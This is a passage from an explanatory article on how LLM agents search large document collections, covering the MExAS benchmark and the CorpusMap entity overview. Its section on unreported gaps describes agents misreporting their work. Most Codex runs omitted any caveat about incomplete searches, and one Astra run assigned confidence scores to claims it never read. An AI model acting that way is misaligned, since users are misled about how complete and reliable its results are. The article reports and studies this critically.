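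Adding GPT-OSS-20B's current reasoning to each query raised its accuracy on the translated collection only from 11.9% to 14.6%, with slightly fewer searches. Lu and colleagues recommend that agents learn to recognise which languages the evidence is in and search in those languages, but they didn't test this. An agent would first need to know which languages the collection contains. If the pump company's Osaka warehouse writes its leave rules in Japanese, an English-speaking employee's question would give the agent no reason to search in Japanese.

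### Finding every relevant document

A BrowseComp-Plus question has one answer, so an agent can stop when it finds it, but the manager's question about leaking seals requires every relevant report. In November 2026, *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson) tested tasks of this second kind.

The researchers built ten collections in fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, each with between 4,676 and 290,956 documents. The agent has to return every document that meets a condition, such as every medical paper that reports kidney injury as a reaction to a drug. About 5% of the documents qualify. Every document has a label, so the researchers can count the ones an agent missed.

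GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for letting models write and run code. Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, where it could hand work to sub-agents running a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent did each task ten times, each time on a different random half of the collection. The researchers also had a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, read one half of each collection from start to finish in batches of up to 20 documents.

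In the table, precision and recall count documents instead of claims, and F1 combines the two. The cost is for one run of all ten tasks.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens processed per token in the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9 | 62.8 | 56.4 | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 64.4 | 2.56 | $317 |
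| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 43.5 | 80.8 | 54.5 | 1.61 | $29 |

To separate searching from judging, Zhang and colleagues also gave the three agents samples of 100 documents. The agents' F1 scores on those samples were between 92.9% and 94.0%, about 30 points above the best score on the large collections.

That gap overstates the difficulty of searching, because half the documents in the small samples were right answers. Suppose an agent accepts 93% of the right documents and 7% of the wrong ones. In a sample that is half right answers, its precision is 93%. In a collection where only 5% are right, its precision falls to 41% and its F1 to 57%, even if it reads every word. The labels also contain mistakes. When GPT-6.2 Sol checked 1,000 documents that the agents had returned but that were labeled wrong, it judged that 58.5% met the condition.

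Recall is the better measure here because it doesn't depend on how many wrong documents surround the right ones. All three agents had about 93% recall on the small samples. On the half collections, Opus fell to 82% and the two Codex agents to 63% and 70%.

The Codex agents also missed more as the collections grew. When the collections went from a tenth of their full size to full size, Sol's average recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% and Astra's from 84.3% to 53.1%. Opus's fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

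### Rules and sub-agents

The difference came from how the agents worked. In one run, Sol was given a collection of 290,956 pairs, each containing a statement and a passage, and had to find every statement that its passage contradicted. It printed 295 documents and wrote a program that looked for signs of contradiction, such as negation or mismatched dates. It ran the program on the whole collection, checked samples of the matches, and revised the program's rules several times.

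No text from 287,809 of the documents reached the model. Zhang and colleagues measured this by checking whether any five-word sequence unique to a given document appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Sol found 2,057 of the 11,638 contradictions, or 17.7%. The rules found 1,523 of those 2,057 without the model reading the documents, but they couldn't find a contradiction that Sol hadn't described.

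On the same task, Opus split the collection into 179 files and had Haiku sub-agents label every pair. Its recall was 79.7%. The sub-agents marked 5,161 pairs as possible but uncertain contradictions. Opus checked 30 of these, judged about 23 to be real, and included all 5,161 in its answer. According to the dataset's labels, only 26.4% of the 5,161 were contradictions, which helped lower precision to 54.9%.

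Some tasks can't be reduced to rules. In the programming collection, the agent had to find solutions that an online judge had rejected. Sol ran each program on the examples in the problem statement, but 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed all the examples and failed only on hidden tests. Sol missed 197 of those 221, while Opus, whose sub-agents also read the code, returned 214 of them.

Opus didn't always have its sub-agents read everything. For the medical papers on drug reactions, it first filtered the collection by keyword and sent the sub-agents only excerpts. The excerpts from one paper discussed low platelet counts as an effect of COVID-19, but a passage that Opus had left out discussed them as a possible effect of a drug. The sub-agent gave the paper a low score without opening the full text, and Opus discarded it.

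### Gaps the agents didn't report

Missing documents do less harm if the user knows that the search was incomplete. Zhang and colleagues checked the final messages from all 300 runs on the half collections. Of the 200 Codex messages, 184 didn't acknowledge that the search might have missed something. The other 16 were often specific, and one read "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed". In 72 of its 100 runs, Opus acknowledged that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 more it mentioned a limitation of its method.

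The agents that had read the least were therefore the least likely to warn the user. If Sol gave a manager 150 service reports without a caveat, the manager might reasonably assume there were only 150.

One of Astra's runs is more troubling, because the agent attached confidence scores to documents it hadn't read. Its task was to search 25,252 claims for those that Wikipedia evidence refuted. The agent recorded its own verdict on about a tenth of the claims. For most of the rest, its program filled in "not refuted" with a confidence between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on how many of the claim's words appeared in the evidence. One claim swapped two reviewers' ratings, and the program didn't detect the error because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

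### The price of reading everything

GPT-6 Luna matched Opus's recall at less than a tenth of the cost by reading every document in order, but more than half of the documents it returned were wrong according to the labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check its results, which would cost far less than running the stronger model on the whole collection, but they didn't test this.

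Having Luna read all 100,000 of the example company's passages would cost roughly $12 to $17, based on the rates for two of the ten collections, whose documents are about as long as the company's passages. That would be reasonable for an annual count of seal failures but far too much for a question about half days.

The count would still need checking, because a model with Luna's average recall and precision would find about 194 of the 240 leaking-seal reports and wrongly return about 250 others, for a total near 450. Recognising a leaking seal is probably easier than spotting a wrong diagnosis, so the real errors might be smaller. But only 0.24% of the company's passages mention the fault, so the model has many more chances to accept a passage that doesn't.

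### A map of the collection

Another approach is to prepare an overview that the agent can consult before and during a search. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, September 2026) proposed one called CorpusMap, which organises a collection around the people, projects, products and other entities that appear in more than one document.

A language model first samples the collection and lists the types of entity worth recording. The software then finds the entities in each document and works out which names in different documents refer to the same thing. Each entity gets a page with a short description, key facts labelled with their sources, and links to every document that mentions it. For each question, the agent receives the file paths of documents linked to the relevant pages. It can follow other links or search the original files at any time.

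The researchers compared CorpusMap with four other overviews and with no overview, using questions about company documents and product help articles. Most of the questions needed evidence from several documents. The scores range from 0 to 100 and combine answer quality with how much of the evidence the agent found.

| Overview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
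| None | 66.1 | 53.9 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| A summary page for each document | 66.4 | 55.7 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| A summary page for each folder or other group | 61.1 | 47.6 | 43.8 | 31.2 |
| A wiki that the model organises freely | 64.5 | 54.4 | 58.7 | 65.2 |
| A tree of topics | 45.5 | 37.3 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| CorpusMap | 72.6 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 74.7 |

CorpusMap raised the score with every model and used 34% to 57% fewer input tokens than searching without an overview. The other overviews mostly made no difference or made things worse, even though the agents could still search the original files.

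Jeong and colleagues think the topic tree failed because it puts each document in only one or a few branches, so an agent that picks the wrong branch may never reach it. In one case, the answer was in a draft and a later specification, which were both in the same branch. The agent looked through several other branches, found neither document, and concluded that no such document existed. With CorpusMap, the agent opened the page for a related work item, followed a link to the draft, and used terms from the draft to find the page that linked to the specification.

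The other overviews have different weaknesses. A page about one document doesn't tell the agent which other documents to read with it. In a wiki, the model has to decide what deserves a page and what to merge, and it may decide badly. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

Building the map for a collection of 2,819 documents cost up to $4,732 with GPT-5.5 but no more than $75 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The cheaper map still raised GPT-5.5's score on that collection from 65.6 to 73.6, while the expensive one raised it to 76.6. The company would also have to control access to the pages. Checking permissions on the original files wouldn't be enough, because a page about an employee might combine facts from a public directory and a confidential salary file.

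### What an agent can know about its collection

Agents gain most in the first sense of awareness, the ability to get a particular item. If one query fails, the model can try another or open a file and look for a name, though it still depends on the search tool.

They can also learn something about what the collection contains. An agent with access to the files can list their names and count them, and it can see from CorpusMap's pages which projects and people recur. If the company's map had a page for leaking seals, the number of links on it would be close to the count the manager wants, provided the software had recognised "water coming past the gasket" as the same fault. Jeong and colleagues didn't test counting.

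Agents that run their own searches still have trouble telling what their knowledge base lacks. If grep finds no match for "gym" in any file, the agent can conclude that the string isn't there, but not that the company offers no gym benefit, because a policy might call it a "fitness allowance". An agent with only an embedding search can't even confirm that the string is absent, because the search returns the nearest passages whether or not they contain it.

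An agent's software can record every command and result, so how much of the collection it has examined should be the easiest thing for the agent to know. But the model often doesn't have that record, because long searches fill the prompt and some agents delete old results as they go. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4 nano, the most accurate version replaced older results with short placeholders, and by the end of a run its prompt retained only 27% of the documents containing the answer.

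Sub-agents make the question even harder to answer. In Opus's 100 MExAS runs, a Haiku sub-agent received most of the text for 79% of the documents, but Opus itself received that much for only about 1%. Opus had received no text from 78% of the correct documents it returned. It wrote the final message, but its information about the collection came mainly from other models' labels.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the model's coverage from the tools' output. Ordinary software could do the same after every search and print the result beside the answer, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the model to report it. For Sol's search for contradictions, the printed line would have been "Text examined from 3,147 of 290,956 documents".
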